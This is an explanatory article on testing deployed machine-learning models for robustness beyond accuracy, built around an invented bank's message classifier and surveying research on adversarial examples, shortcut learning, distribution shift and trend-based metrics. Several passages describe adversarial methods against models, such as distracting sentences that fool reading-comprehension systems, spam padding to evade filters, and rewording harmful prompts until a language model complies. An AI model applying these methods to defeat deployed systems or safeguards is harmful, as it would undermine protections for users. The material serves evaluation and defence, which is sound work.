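# Testing deployed models beyond accuracy with synthetic adversarial test sets

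## What accuracy measures and what robustness adds

Accuracy, the usual test of a machine-learning model, is the share of test items the model gets right. Robustness testing adds a check on whether the model still answers correctly when its inputs change in ways that shouldn't matter, or when someone changes them to make it fail. Ordinary test data contains few such inputs, so testers build a synthetic adversarial test set, using a program or another model to generate cases that they design or select to provoke failures.

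A hypothetical bank uses a classifier to route each customer message to a department, such as lost cards or disputed payments. The developers kept 1,000 messages out of training, and the classifier routes 950 of them correctly, so its accuracy is 95%.

### Accuracy as an estimate

The bank has little interest in those 1,000 messages for their own sake. The 95% matters as an estimate of how the classifier will do on messages that have yet to arrive. Write D for the distribution of messages, meaning which messages come in and how often, each paired with its correct department y. Write h(x) for the department that the classifier picks for message x. The quantity the bank wants is then:

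accuracy = Pr( h(x) = y ), with (x, y) drawn from D

Nobody can compute this probability directly because D is unknown, but the bank can estimate it as the share of its sample that the classifier gets right. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) expresses the same idea as loss, a penalty for mistakes averaged over the distribution. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a right answer, accuracy is one minus the average loss.

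The quality of the estimate depends on the sample. Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021), in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, advise evaluators at the US Department of Defense to use test items that played no part in training, and to check both the size and the variety of the test set. A larger sample reduces random error in the estimate. But if the sample leaves out, say, messages typed in a hurry on a phone, the estimate is off by an unknown amount, and collecting more of the same kinds of messages won't correct it.

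*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Generalized accuracy carries more uncertainty because the test questions are themselves a sample. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The bank's 95% is useful only as a measure of generalized accuracy, and even then it covers only messages like the ones in the sample.

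All of this assumes that test items and the inputs met in use are independent draws from the same distribution. When the inputs in use come from a different distribution, this is called a distribution shift. For example, the bank launches a new product, or a younger group of customers who write differently signs up, and the old 95% no longer describes the new traffic. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, calls the line between data inside and outside a distribution arbitrary, and points out that the distance between inputs is a poor guide to difficulty. Two photographs of one object from different angles may share almost no pixel values and both be easy to classify, while an image nearly identical to an easy one can be misclassified.

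A more awkward kind of shift depends on the model itself. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume the data does not change in response to the classifier. But spammers and fraudsters study what the filter blocks and send something else, so performance can fall quickly after deployment. Dalvi and colleagues argue that methods built to follow gradual drift do not solve this, because they do not account for such reactions. Accuracy has other known flaws (where one class dominates, a model that always guesses that class scores well), but for robustness the problem is that accuracy averages over one distribution, and an adversary can choose inputs from outside it.

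### Three further quantities

Before measuring anything about altered inputs, a tester has to state which alterations count. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) uses the term perturbation set for the changes a test allows to an input, such as small changes to pixels or rotations of an image. For the bank, the set might contain any single typing error, or any swap of a word for a synonym. Let S be the set, t one change in it, and t(x) the message x after that change. Let S also include the option of changing nothing, and suppose for now that no change in S alters the right answer.

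The average case asks how the model does when chance picks the change:

average-case correctness = Pr( h(t(x)) = y ), with (x, y) drawn from D and t drawn at random from S

The rule for drawing t is part of the definition, because typing errors drawn in proportion to how often people make them will give a different figure from errors drawn uniformly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use an average of this sort in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* to test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. They rephrase the instructions ("cancel my subscription" becomes "end my plan"), measure accuracy again, and divide it by the accuracy on the original wording, capping the ratio at 1. They test only natural variation, not changes chosen by an adversary.

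For the worst case, the model must survive everything in the set:

worst-case correctness = Pr( h(t(x)) = y for every t in S )

The model fails an item if it fails on any one change to it. Under the natural security measure in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, an attacker who can use several kinds of change picks the most damaging change of any kind for each input. Averaging the scores for the separate kinds would understate what such an attacker can do.

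Agreement drops the right answer from the formula altogether:

agreement = Pr( h(t(x)) is the same for every t in S )

A tester can therefore measure agreement on unlabelled messages. However, perfect agreement doesn't show that a classifier is accurate, because one that sends every message to the loans department would also achieve it.

Worst-case correctness can never exceed accuracy, average-case correctness or agreement, because an item counts towards it only if the model answers correctly under every change, including no change. Either accuracy or average-case correctness can be the higher of the two, as a model may do slightly better on reworded questions than on the originals.

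The gaps between these quantities can be large. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model paraphrase questions from four benchmarks, discarded paraphrases that failed checks of meaning, and tested 13 older models on the rest. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on the original wording and 37.4% on average across the wordings. But the graded result (correct, incorrect or not attempted) changed with the wording in about 30% of the question sets. The two scores don't show these changes because the questions GPT-4.1 lost under one wording were offset by questions it gained under another.

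Newer models are much stronger, but the gap persists. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 recent models on questions that are easy for people. The top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when credit for a question required four correct tries out of four on it and on each of three close variants. This rule is stricter than the worst-case formula above because it tests repetition as well as rewording, and both contribute to the shortfall.

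S is usually too large to test in full. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which introduces a paraphrase generator of the same name, reports the error rate on one paraphrase per question and a worst-case rate that counts a failure if any of five paraphrases produces a wrong answer. Both rates cover only questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. A model that answers all five paraphrases correctly might still fail on a sixth, so a worst-case score from a partial search is an upper bound on true worst-case correctness, and adding more paraphrases cannot raise it.

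Researchers disagree about how much weight the worst case deserves. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) criticises worst-case accuracy for recording only whether a successful change exists. A defence that stops most of the harmful changes around every input, but never all of them, scores 0%, the same as no defence. Robey and colleagues propose a compromise in which an item counts as failed only if the share of changes that break it exceeds a small fixed tolerance. Their premise is that a few rare changes drive worst-case results. The choice of measure should depend on who or what will alter the inputs. A tolerance is sensible when the changes come from bad lighting or clumsy typing, but much less reassuring when they come from an attacker who is looking for exactly those rare changes and needs only one.

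Papers define "robustness" differently, so a robustness score should be read with its definition. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023), for instance, defines average-case robustness as the probability that a prediction stays the same near a given input. This definition combines average-case measurement, which draws nearby inputs at random, with agreement, which compares the model's answers with each other.

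### "Synthetic" and "adversarial" are separate properties

Suppose a program swaps two neighbouring letters at a random place in a customer's message, so that "lost card" becomes "lost crad". The new message is synthetic because software made it, but it isn't adversarial, because the program wasn't designed to fool the classifier and didn't use it to choose the swap. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) makes the same distinction, describing random changes as statistically independent of the input or the classifier, and adversarial changes as crafted to fool the classifier.

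A trick question written by hand is the reverse case, adversarial but not synthetic. *Humanity's First Exam* started with questions its research team wrote and kept one only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This selection for failure makes the questions adversarial. In one recurring failure, models gave the textbook answer to a familiar riddle whose key condition had been changed.

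The paraphrases of Faghih and colleagues are synthetic and deliberately non-adversarial. *Hallucination-R1* uses synthetic paraphrases that are adversarial, from a generator trained to keep a question's meaning while causing a question-answering model to get it wrong. Confusing the two kinds leads to misread scores. A score of 85% on random rewordings is a rough estimate of the accuracy customers will see, if the rewordings resemble theirs. The same score on cases chosen for their difficulty depends on how they were chosen as well as on the model.

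### From spam filters to language models

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the study of adversarial inputs to spam filtering in 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues modelled it as a game between a classifier and an adversary who is penalized for every change to a message. Many papers date the field to the image experiments of 2013 and 2014, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception.

Soon afterwards, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* measured how well spammers could evade filters by padding messages with words typical of legitimate mail. They built two filters from 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages. Adding random dictionary words made the messages look *more* like spam, probably because spammers were already doing it. Words chosen by comparing ordinary English with known spam worked far better, and with the right source text, adding fewer than 150 of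 them got half of the blocked spam past either filter. An attacker who could send test messages and see the verdicts needed only 30 words. A tester who tried only random words would have concluded that padding was harmless.

Image experiments showed the same contrast more starkly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used an optimisation procedure to look for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer, and named the results "adversarial examples". One of their networks for reading handwritten digits had a test error of 1.64% but misclassified every image altered against it. The procedure enlarged the changes until every image failed, so the 100% error rate is less informative than how small the changes were. Random noise nearly twice as large caused no errors in the same network, and noise about five times as large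 caused 5%. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then introduced a simple, fast way to generate such images, which they described as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" of ordinary ones.

Text needed a different approach from images because readers can see every changed word, while a change of a few pixels can go unnoticed. Tests for text therefore depend on whether the meaning is preserved. Faghih and colleagues credit Ribeiro and colleagues with formalising the requirement for language systems as the invariance test, in which testers change the wording but keep the meaning, then check that the output stays the same. This is a practical form of the agreement measure, and it is a behavioural test because it uses only the system's inputs and outputs.

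### The bank's robustness test

For its own test, the invented bank takes 200 of the 1,000 held-out messages as original items. The classifier routed 190 of these correctly, the same proportion as in the full set. Software makes four variants of each original, and reviewers check that every variant still has a known correct department. An original and its four variants form a family, so the test contains 200 families and 800 variants.

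The classifier gets 680 of the 800 variants right. The worst-case score depends on whether the 120 errors are concentrated in a few families or spread across many, which can't be determined from the total alone.

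## Does high accuracy already show that a model is robust?

For some kinds of change, high accuracy nearly does show that a model is robust. Across large collections of image classifiers, accuracy on ordinary test images predicts accuracy on freshly collected ones with very little error. For other kinds of change, accuracy barely predicts robustness, and on one theoretical task a very accurate classifier must be easy to fool. Robustness tests take time and money, and the bank could skip them if 95% accuracy were enough to show that its model is robust.

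### Shortcuts that training and test data share

Held-out data usually comes from the same source as the training data, so it contains the same accidental patterns. Suppose almost every message in the bank's archive containing the word "stolen" is about a lost card. A classifier that relies on that word will do well on held-out messages, then misroute a customer who wants a refund for a stolen parcel. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. Two experiments on older language systems show how much a shortcut can inflate a score.

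Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, used SQuAD, a benchmark in which a system reads a Wikipedia paragraph and picks out the words that answer a question. The score, F1, gives credit for overlap with the right answer. The best system at the time scored 84.7, and people scored 91.2. Jia and Liang suspected that systems were matching keywords, so they ended each paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it.

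A program wrote these sentences. It first altered the question, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign distribution. It then picked a false answer from a fixed list, here "Central Park", and combined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and discarded any sentence that contradicted the right answer. This left up to five sentences per question, and each system's score on a question was its lowest across those sentences.

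On 1,000 questions, the average F1 of 16 published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but Jia and Liang attribute much of that drop to ordinary slips, which are more likely when the worst of five attempts counts. With one added sentence picked at random, human F1 fell only 3.4 points, while the systems' average still fell to about 47.

The ranking of the systems also changed. The system that scored highest on ordinary questions, at 81.1, fell to 39.4 on the adversarial ones. The system in seventh place on ordinary questions, at 78.5, had the highest adversarial score, 46.6. A simple baseline was last on both tests, so ordinary accuracy did identify the very weak system, but it was a poor guide to which of the good systems would do well on adversarial questions.

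In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that models treat a sentence as implying any other sentence built from its words. This shortcut correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but wrongly predicts that it also implies "The judge paid the actor". In the training set of MNLI, the collection they used, 2,158 examples agreed with the shortcut and 261 contradicted it.

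Their test set, HANS, covers this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. It has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each, and the shortcuts give the right answer on exactly half of the examples. BERT, then a leading language model, scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, it scored between 95% and 99% where the shortcuts worked and between 4% and 16% where they failed. Guessing would have scored 50%. Crowdworkers scored about the same on both halves (75% and 77%), so the examples where the shortcuts failed weren't simply harder.

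McCoy and colleagues then retrained BERT with 30,000 extra examples in the style of HANS. Its score on the half where the shortcuts fail rose to 100%, while its MNLI accuracy only went from 84.1% to 84.4%, so MNLI barely distinguished a model that relied on the shortcuts from one that didn't. Some of the gain came from familiarity with the templates, though. In one variation, the extra examples included passive sentences where the shortcut fails but none where it works. BERT then scored 0% on the omitted kind, probably because it had learned that the shortcut fails for every passive sentence. On a separate test of word overlap, the retrained model improved from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

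The models in both experiments are long out of date, and a current model's score on either test would be no evidence about shortcuts that the test doesn't target. Still, if a shortcut works on the held-out data, a high score there can't rule out that the model is using it.

### Models with the same accuracy can behave differently

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that models trained in the same way on the same data often have different weaknesses. Shortcuts in the data are therefore not the whole problem. A training process is underspecified when it could produce many models that all do equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary details, such as the random seed that sets the model's starting values, determine which one it produces.

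D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Models with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images could therefore differ by almost five points on pixelated ones, which is the gap between one standard deviation above the average and one below. For every type of damage they examined, the correlation between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on damaged images was consistent with zero.

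A larger classifier, first trained on 300 million other images, showed the same effect. Its 30 versions averaged 86.2% accuracy on ordinary images with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the standard deviation was 1.9 points on images with altered contrast. The effect was milder on photographs of objects in unusual settings, where accuracy varied about twice as much as on ordinary images for the smaller model and five times as much for the larger one.

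The medical results are more tentative. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina, and the versions differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from that camera, against 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference remained statistically significant after they allowed for sample size. They also compared the accuracy of a model that classifies skin conditions across four skin types. Accuracy varied more than chance would readily explain for only one type, and they call that result exploratory.

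For the bank, this means that a robustness score applies only to the trained classifier that was tested. If the developers retrain it with a new seed and get 95% accuracy again, the old robustness result may no longer hold. More broadly, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that developers should retest the affected parts when a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid.

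### An adversary can repeat a rare failure

Accuracy weights each failure by how often it occurs in ordinary use. Suppose one odd phrasing always sends a disputed payment to the wrong department, and one message in 10,000 contains it. This lowers the classifier's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, and a test set of 1,000 messages has only about a 10% chance of containing the phrasing. But a fraudster who discovers the phrasing can put it in every message, and the same classifier will then fail on all of them.

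Jia and Liang found that systems' scores fell further when an attacker had more freedom to choose the input. Four of their systems averaged 75.7 on ordinary questions. Adding one sentence, chosen without reference to the system, lowered the average to about 43. Trying up to five sentences and keeping the most damaging one lowered it to 31.3. In a further experiment, a program assembled ten words one at a time, checking how each change affected the system's answer, and the average fell to 6.7. These last additions were gibberish, and no person checked that they left the right answer unchanged. Even so, the score of 75.7 on ordinary questions did not show how far the average would fall under each attack.

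### Accuracy leaves out repeatability and severity

An accuracy of 60% could describe an AI agent that always completes the same 60% of its tasks, or one that has a 60% chance of completing any task on a given day. The first is much easier to work with, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it. Accuracy also doesn't measure how serious a failure is, so a misnamed folder and a deleted database each count as one failure.

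Rabanser and colleagues built twelve metrics to capture such differences. The metrics cover whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how often and how badly it breaks rules. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors.

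Each model attempted every task five times. To measure whether outcomes repeat, Rabanser and colleagues take the share p of a task's attempts that succeed, compute (2p − 1)², and average over the tasks. An agent with 60% accuracy scores 1 if it always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always fails on the others, but 0.04 if it succeeds on three of its five attempts at every task.

They found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, much less than accuracy did. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents coped well with simulated technical faults and changed data formats, but some handled reworded instructions much better than others. The newest models did modestly better on rewording.

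This supports separate measurement, but the headline finding needs some qualification. The overall score deliberately excludes safety because an average would hide rare disasters. Safety is also one of the areas where the newest models improved most, with markedly fewer rule violations on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models often repeat their outcomes at least as consistently as larger ones. This may be partly because the formula gives full marks to an agent that fails a task every time. The study excludes adversarial attacks, so it shows that accuracy is an incomplete guide to ordinary use but doesn't test what an attacker could do.

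Rabanser and colleagues say that high capability guarantees reliability only at 100% accuracy, when a model would succeed every time. Below that, they argue, two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways, and current agents are well short of 100% on realistic tasks.

### Under many natural shifts, accuracy is a good predictor

The evidence on the other side is also strong. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on data from the training distribution and data from a different distribution. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, the points fell almost exactly on a line for many pairs of datasets.

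R² measures how well the line fits, from 0 when it explains nothing to 1 when every point lies on it. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and tested on a newer collection made in the same way, R² was 0.997. For 162 models of satellite images, tested on later years and on the worst-performing region of the world, it was 0.984. With artificial fog added to the test images, it was 0.990. The pattern held for both simple methods and neural networks, and changing the model size, training time or amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it.

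The line lies below the diagonal because models lose accuracy on the new data. The loss is sometimes large, but it is predictable. The line is straight only on the probit scale, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%, so that the step from 98% to 99% is larger than the step from 50% to 51%.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why such lines appear, and it also shows where they should break. Picture two classes as clouds of points in a space with d dimensions, one centred at μ and the other at −μ, each with spread σ. A linear classifier chooses a direction w, of length 1, and decides by how far a point lies along it. Now the distribution shifts: the centre μ is multiplied by a and moved a distance b in some direction u, also of length 1, the opposite centre mirrors it, and the spread is multiplied by c. With Φ⁻¹ for the conversion to the stretched scale, the two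 accuracies are related by:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (a/c) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (b/(cσ)) · (w·u)

The first term is the same straight line for every classifier. The second depends on w·u, which measures how closely the direction of the shift, u, lines up with the classifier's direction, w. If the shift is unrelated to the classifier, u is effectively random. Two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, so w·u is close to zero and only the line remains. But an adversary who knows the classifier can choose u to point directly against w, which makes w·u equal to −1 regardless of the number of dimensions.

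Miller and colleagues ran a simulation with a = 0.7, b = 0.5, c = 1 and 100,000 dimensions. If σ is 1, a random shift lowers a classifier's accuracy from 95% to about 87.5%, and the result typically varies by a few hundredths of a percentage point depending on the shift's direction. If an adversary moves the centres by the same distance, accuracy falls to about 74%. The formula describes much simpler data than photographs or bank messages, but it isolates the condition that matters, which is whether someone chose the change with the model in mind.

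Some shifts break the pattern without any adversary. When Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. The worst case was a set of tissue samples used to detect tumours. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on samples from a new hospital, so testing at the familiar hospitals could not have shown which models would fail.

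Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data, combined with features irrelevant to the right answer, can reverse the trend, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on the shifted data. This matters to the bank if its archive contains many messages that staff filed under the wrong department.

These lines are consistent with D'Amour and colleagues' finding that ordinary accuracy predicted almost nothing among 50 identically trained models, because those models differed in accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Miller and colleagues compared models across a wide range of accuracies, and a trend that is clear over 50 points can be invisible within a tenth of a point. Accuracy can therefore help a buyer rule out a much weaker model, but not choose between two models that are both at about 95%.

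### Effective robustness

If accuracy on new data mostly follows ordinary accuracy, a better score on a robustness test may only mean that the model is better in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that removes this effect in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They illustrate the problem with two models. The first scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model has the higher shifted score, but its accuracy fell by 14 points, compared with five for the first.

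Their measure, effective robustness, is the difference between a model's shifted accuracy and the accuracy that the trend predicts for it:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − trend(ordinary accuracy)

The trend is a line fitted to models not designed to be especially robust. If the line predicts 71% for a model with 80% ordinary accuracy, and the model actually scores 75%, its effective robustness is +4 points. If the line predicts 80% for a model with 90% ordinary accuracy, and that model scores 76%, its effective robustness is −4 points. A model on the line has an effective robustness of 0, meaning it is as robust as its ordinary accuracy would suggest.

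Taori and colleagues measured the effective robustness of 204 ImageNet models. Ordinary accuracy again predicted accuracy on new photographs very well, and most techniques designed to make models robust gave little or no effective robustness on those photographs. Training on much more data sometimes helped, but the best gains they highlight on new photographs were only about one or two points. One model trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

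Taori and colleagues also found that models with high effective robustness to artificial damage, such as blur or noise, were only slightly more likely to have it on new photographs (a correlation of 0.24). For adversarial changes to pixels, the correlation was effectively zero (−0.05). A good score on a synthetic test therefore can't replace a test on naturally different data, just as ordinary accuracy can't replace the synthetic test. They note that adversarial examples still matter for security, whether or not robustness to them predicts anything else.

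Effective robustness can also mislead when read alone, because a technique may raise it by lowering ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change a technique causes in shifted accuracy. In one test, they scored models on their worst answer in each short run of nearly identical video frames. Models trained to resist adversarial changes averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness, so on average they got fewer of the videos right than the original models without that training.

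### Does robustness cost accuracy?

That loss is an example of a wider pattern. Adversarial training, the usual way to make a model resist attacks, searches for damaging changes to the training examples and trains the model on the altered versions. It often lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. If this drop is unavoidable, accuracy is a misleading guide as well as an incomplete one, because choosing the most accurate model could mean choosing a fragile one.

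*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable on at least one task. Each input in the paper's example has one strong feature, which points to the right class 95% of the time, and many weak features, each only slightly related to the class. A classifier that averages all the weak features can be more than 99% accurate. But an attacker who can change every feature slightly can make all the weak features point to the wrong class. The same change hardly affects the strong feature, which is much larger.

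The proof compares attacked inputs from one class with unaltered inputs from the other. After the attack, the strong feature usually points to the right class and the weak ones to the wrong class. The unaltered inputs look exactly the same in the 5% of cases where their strong feature is misleading. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on at most 1% of all unaltered inputs, so it can be wrong on at most a fifth of that 5%. In the other four fifths it follows the weak features, which is the wrong decision when an attacker has flipped them. It can therefore be right on at most 19% of attacked inputs. With 96% accuracy the limit is 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both unaltered and attacked inputs.

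Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image datasets don't look like this. They measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class in four standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.220. On the same scale, attackers in standard experiments may change each pixel by up to 0.031. After the researchers removed a few duplicates and very noisy images, the gap in all four datasets was at least roughly three times the usual attack size.

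Yang and colleagues then proved that whenever classes are far enough apart, a classifier exists that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. If the classes are more than 2r apart and an attacker can move an input by at most r, the altered input is still closer to its own class than to any other. They conclude that current training methods, rather than the data, cause the loss of accuracy. In their experiments, robust models performed much better on training data than on new data. Adding dropout, a standard technique for narrowing this gap, improved both accuracy and robustness.

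Both theorems are correct but rest on different assumptions. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, a permitted change can make an input look as though it belongs to another class. Yang and colleagues assume that no permitted change can do that, and their measurements suggest that this is reasonable for the image datasets they studied. However, their proof shows only that a suitable classifier exists. Finding it requires knowing where every possible member of each class lies, which no training set can supply. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly places the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that work on new data, and emphasizes the importance of the amount of training data.

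Distance is less useful for text, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a message. The bank's test avoids part of the problem by checking that every variant still has a known correct department. A classifier could therefore in principle get every original and every variant right, although training may not produce one.

Shortcuts offer another explanation for the drop in ordinary accuracy. According to *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026), a model can raise its ordinary accuracy by using any pattern that helps prediction in the data at hand, including patterns that fail elsewhere. Discouraging the model from using these patterns makes it more robust but lowers its ordinary accuracy. The HANS experiment suggests that the effect on accuracy depends on the model. With the extra training examples, BERT's ordinary accuracy rose slightly,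 while that of an older model that ignored word order fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. Accuracy often drops after robustness training, but developers should measure the change in their own model rather than assume a drop.

### Are more capable models more robust?

Most of the recent evidence comes from testing language models with changes to wording or layout. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) makes the clearest case that high accuracy shows robustness, arguing that robustness comes with skill at a task. Models kept their answers under such changes far more often than would be expected by chance given their success rates. No single type of change was consistently the hardest, and small changes, such as replacing spaces with tabs, had minor effects. If changes act like random noise, a model that is good at a task should withstand most of them.

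Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models and found that average accuracy over the paraphrases of a question closely followed accuracy on the original wording. A stricter score, which required a correct answer to every paraphrase, also rose with ordinary accuracy. But it was still lower than ordinary accuracy even for the strongest models, as it was for the much newer models in *Humanity's First Exam*.

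Rankings appear to be more stable than scores. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared 34 language models on original and paraphrased benchmark questions. Few kept the same accuracy, but their order stayed largely the same. Someone could therefore often use the original ranking to pick the model that performs best on paraphrased questions, but not to estimate how often a model will fail.

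A model's size is a less dependable sign of robustness than its accuracy. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 language models with altered vocabulary and sentence structure. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, larger models lost more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. On SQuAD and a test of medical guidelines, larger models tended to lose less. The MMLU result may be partly because some small models were already close to guessing, so their accuracy couldn't fall much further.

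Tests that use a language model to paraphrase questions may also overstate robustness. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures the effect of altered prompts on six multiple-choice benchmarks, found that models coped better with looser kinds of change, such as paraphrases written by a language model. The models may be robust to these changes, but a language model may also make questions easier when it rewrites them, because it tends to standardise the wording. Rabanser and colleagues and Faghih and colleagues also used language models to write their paraphrases, so their results may understate how much real users' wording affects a model.

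None of this shows that capable models resist attack. Accuracy should be a fair predictor of how a model handles rewordings that weren't designed to fool it, since these are like the random direction in Miller and colleagues' formula. But an attacker picks a rewording to make the model fail, which is like choosing the direction that points against the classifier.

### When accuracy can stand in for a robustness test

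Accuracy is a usable proxy for robustness when the inputs change for reasons unrelated to the model and stay close to the data it learned from. Examples include new photographs of the same kinds of object and everyday rewordings of a question. Even then, accuracy is better for ranking clearly different models than for predicting how many inputs a particular model will get wrong. That prediction requires a trend line drawn from tests of several models on the changed data.

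Accuracy is not a usable proxy for robustness when a change breaks a shortcut, as the extra sentences in SQuAD did, or when the inputs come from a source that differs in an unfamiliar way, like the new hospital. It can't show which of several models with nearly equal accuracy is more robust. It is weak evidence of whether a model will repeat a success or how much harm a failure will do. It also gives no assurance against an adversary, who will look for the inputs that ordinary data seldom contains.

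The bank's classifier got 95% of the original messages right and 680 of the 800 variants, or 85%. The bank can't tell from these two figures alone whether the drop is unusual. Perhaps any classifier with 95% accuracy would score about 85% on these variants, or most would score 92%. To find out, the developers would have to run several other classifiers on the same originals and variants, fit a trend relating the two accuracies, and check whether their own classifier falls above or below it.

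## Deciding what to test and what counts as a failure

The bank's 85% on altered messages depends on choices its testers should make before they generate any variants. They must decide which changes to include, what the classifier should do with each, and how bad a wrong answer would be. If they wait until the results are in, they can make the classifier look better by dropping the changes it handles worst or lowering the pass mark.

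### The claims the deployment relies on

The first step is to list the assumptions behind the deployment. The bank assumes that a customer's typing and word choice won't affect which department gets a message. It also assumes that fraud reports, in which the sender says that someone else made a payment, will reach the fraud team even if the sender doesn't want them to. Each assumption must be specific enough for a test to contradict it. "The classifier is robust" is too vague, but "one typing error doesn't change where a fraud report goes" can be tested.

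Outsiders often can't test a developer's published claims by sending prompts to the model. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) collected 56 safety claims from the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are the developers' public accounts of how each model behaves and how they evaluated it. An outsider could test only 29 of the claims with prompts. Most of the others concerned the models' internal workings or evaluations that outsiders couldn't repeat. The researchers then matched the 29 claims to 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, and found that the prompts tested only 17 of them. A benchmark can cover the same topic as a claim, such as self-harm, without testing the claim.

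Each claim also needs its own definition of failure. A model that complies with a harmful request contradicts a claim that it refuses such requests, but not another of the claims, that models would occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts. Refusal was the right test for only nine of the 17 claims. Moshood and colleagues altered the prompts and counted a failure only if the new prompt kept the harmful intent and the model actually complied. Automatic graders flagged 312 apparent failures, and human reviewers confirmed 19 of them. Those 19 still contradicted six of the nine claims.

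For products that generate text or images, Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* recommends taking the list of failures from the product's safety policy, which should define what the product must not produce. Testers then list the ways people will use the product, including uncommon ones.

### Who or what could alter the inputs

Customers mistype and describe the same problem in different words, and software may cut off a long message. These changes don't depend on the classifier, so the bank can estimate how often each one occurs and sample accordingly. But an adversary chooses changes for their effect on the classifier, and testing for that requires a threat model.

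Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to disprove or trivially false. An attacker with no limits could replace the whole message or tamper with the model itself.

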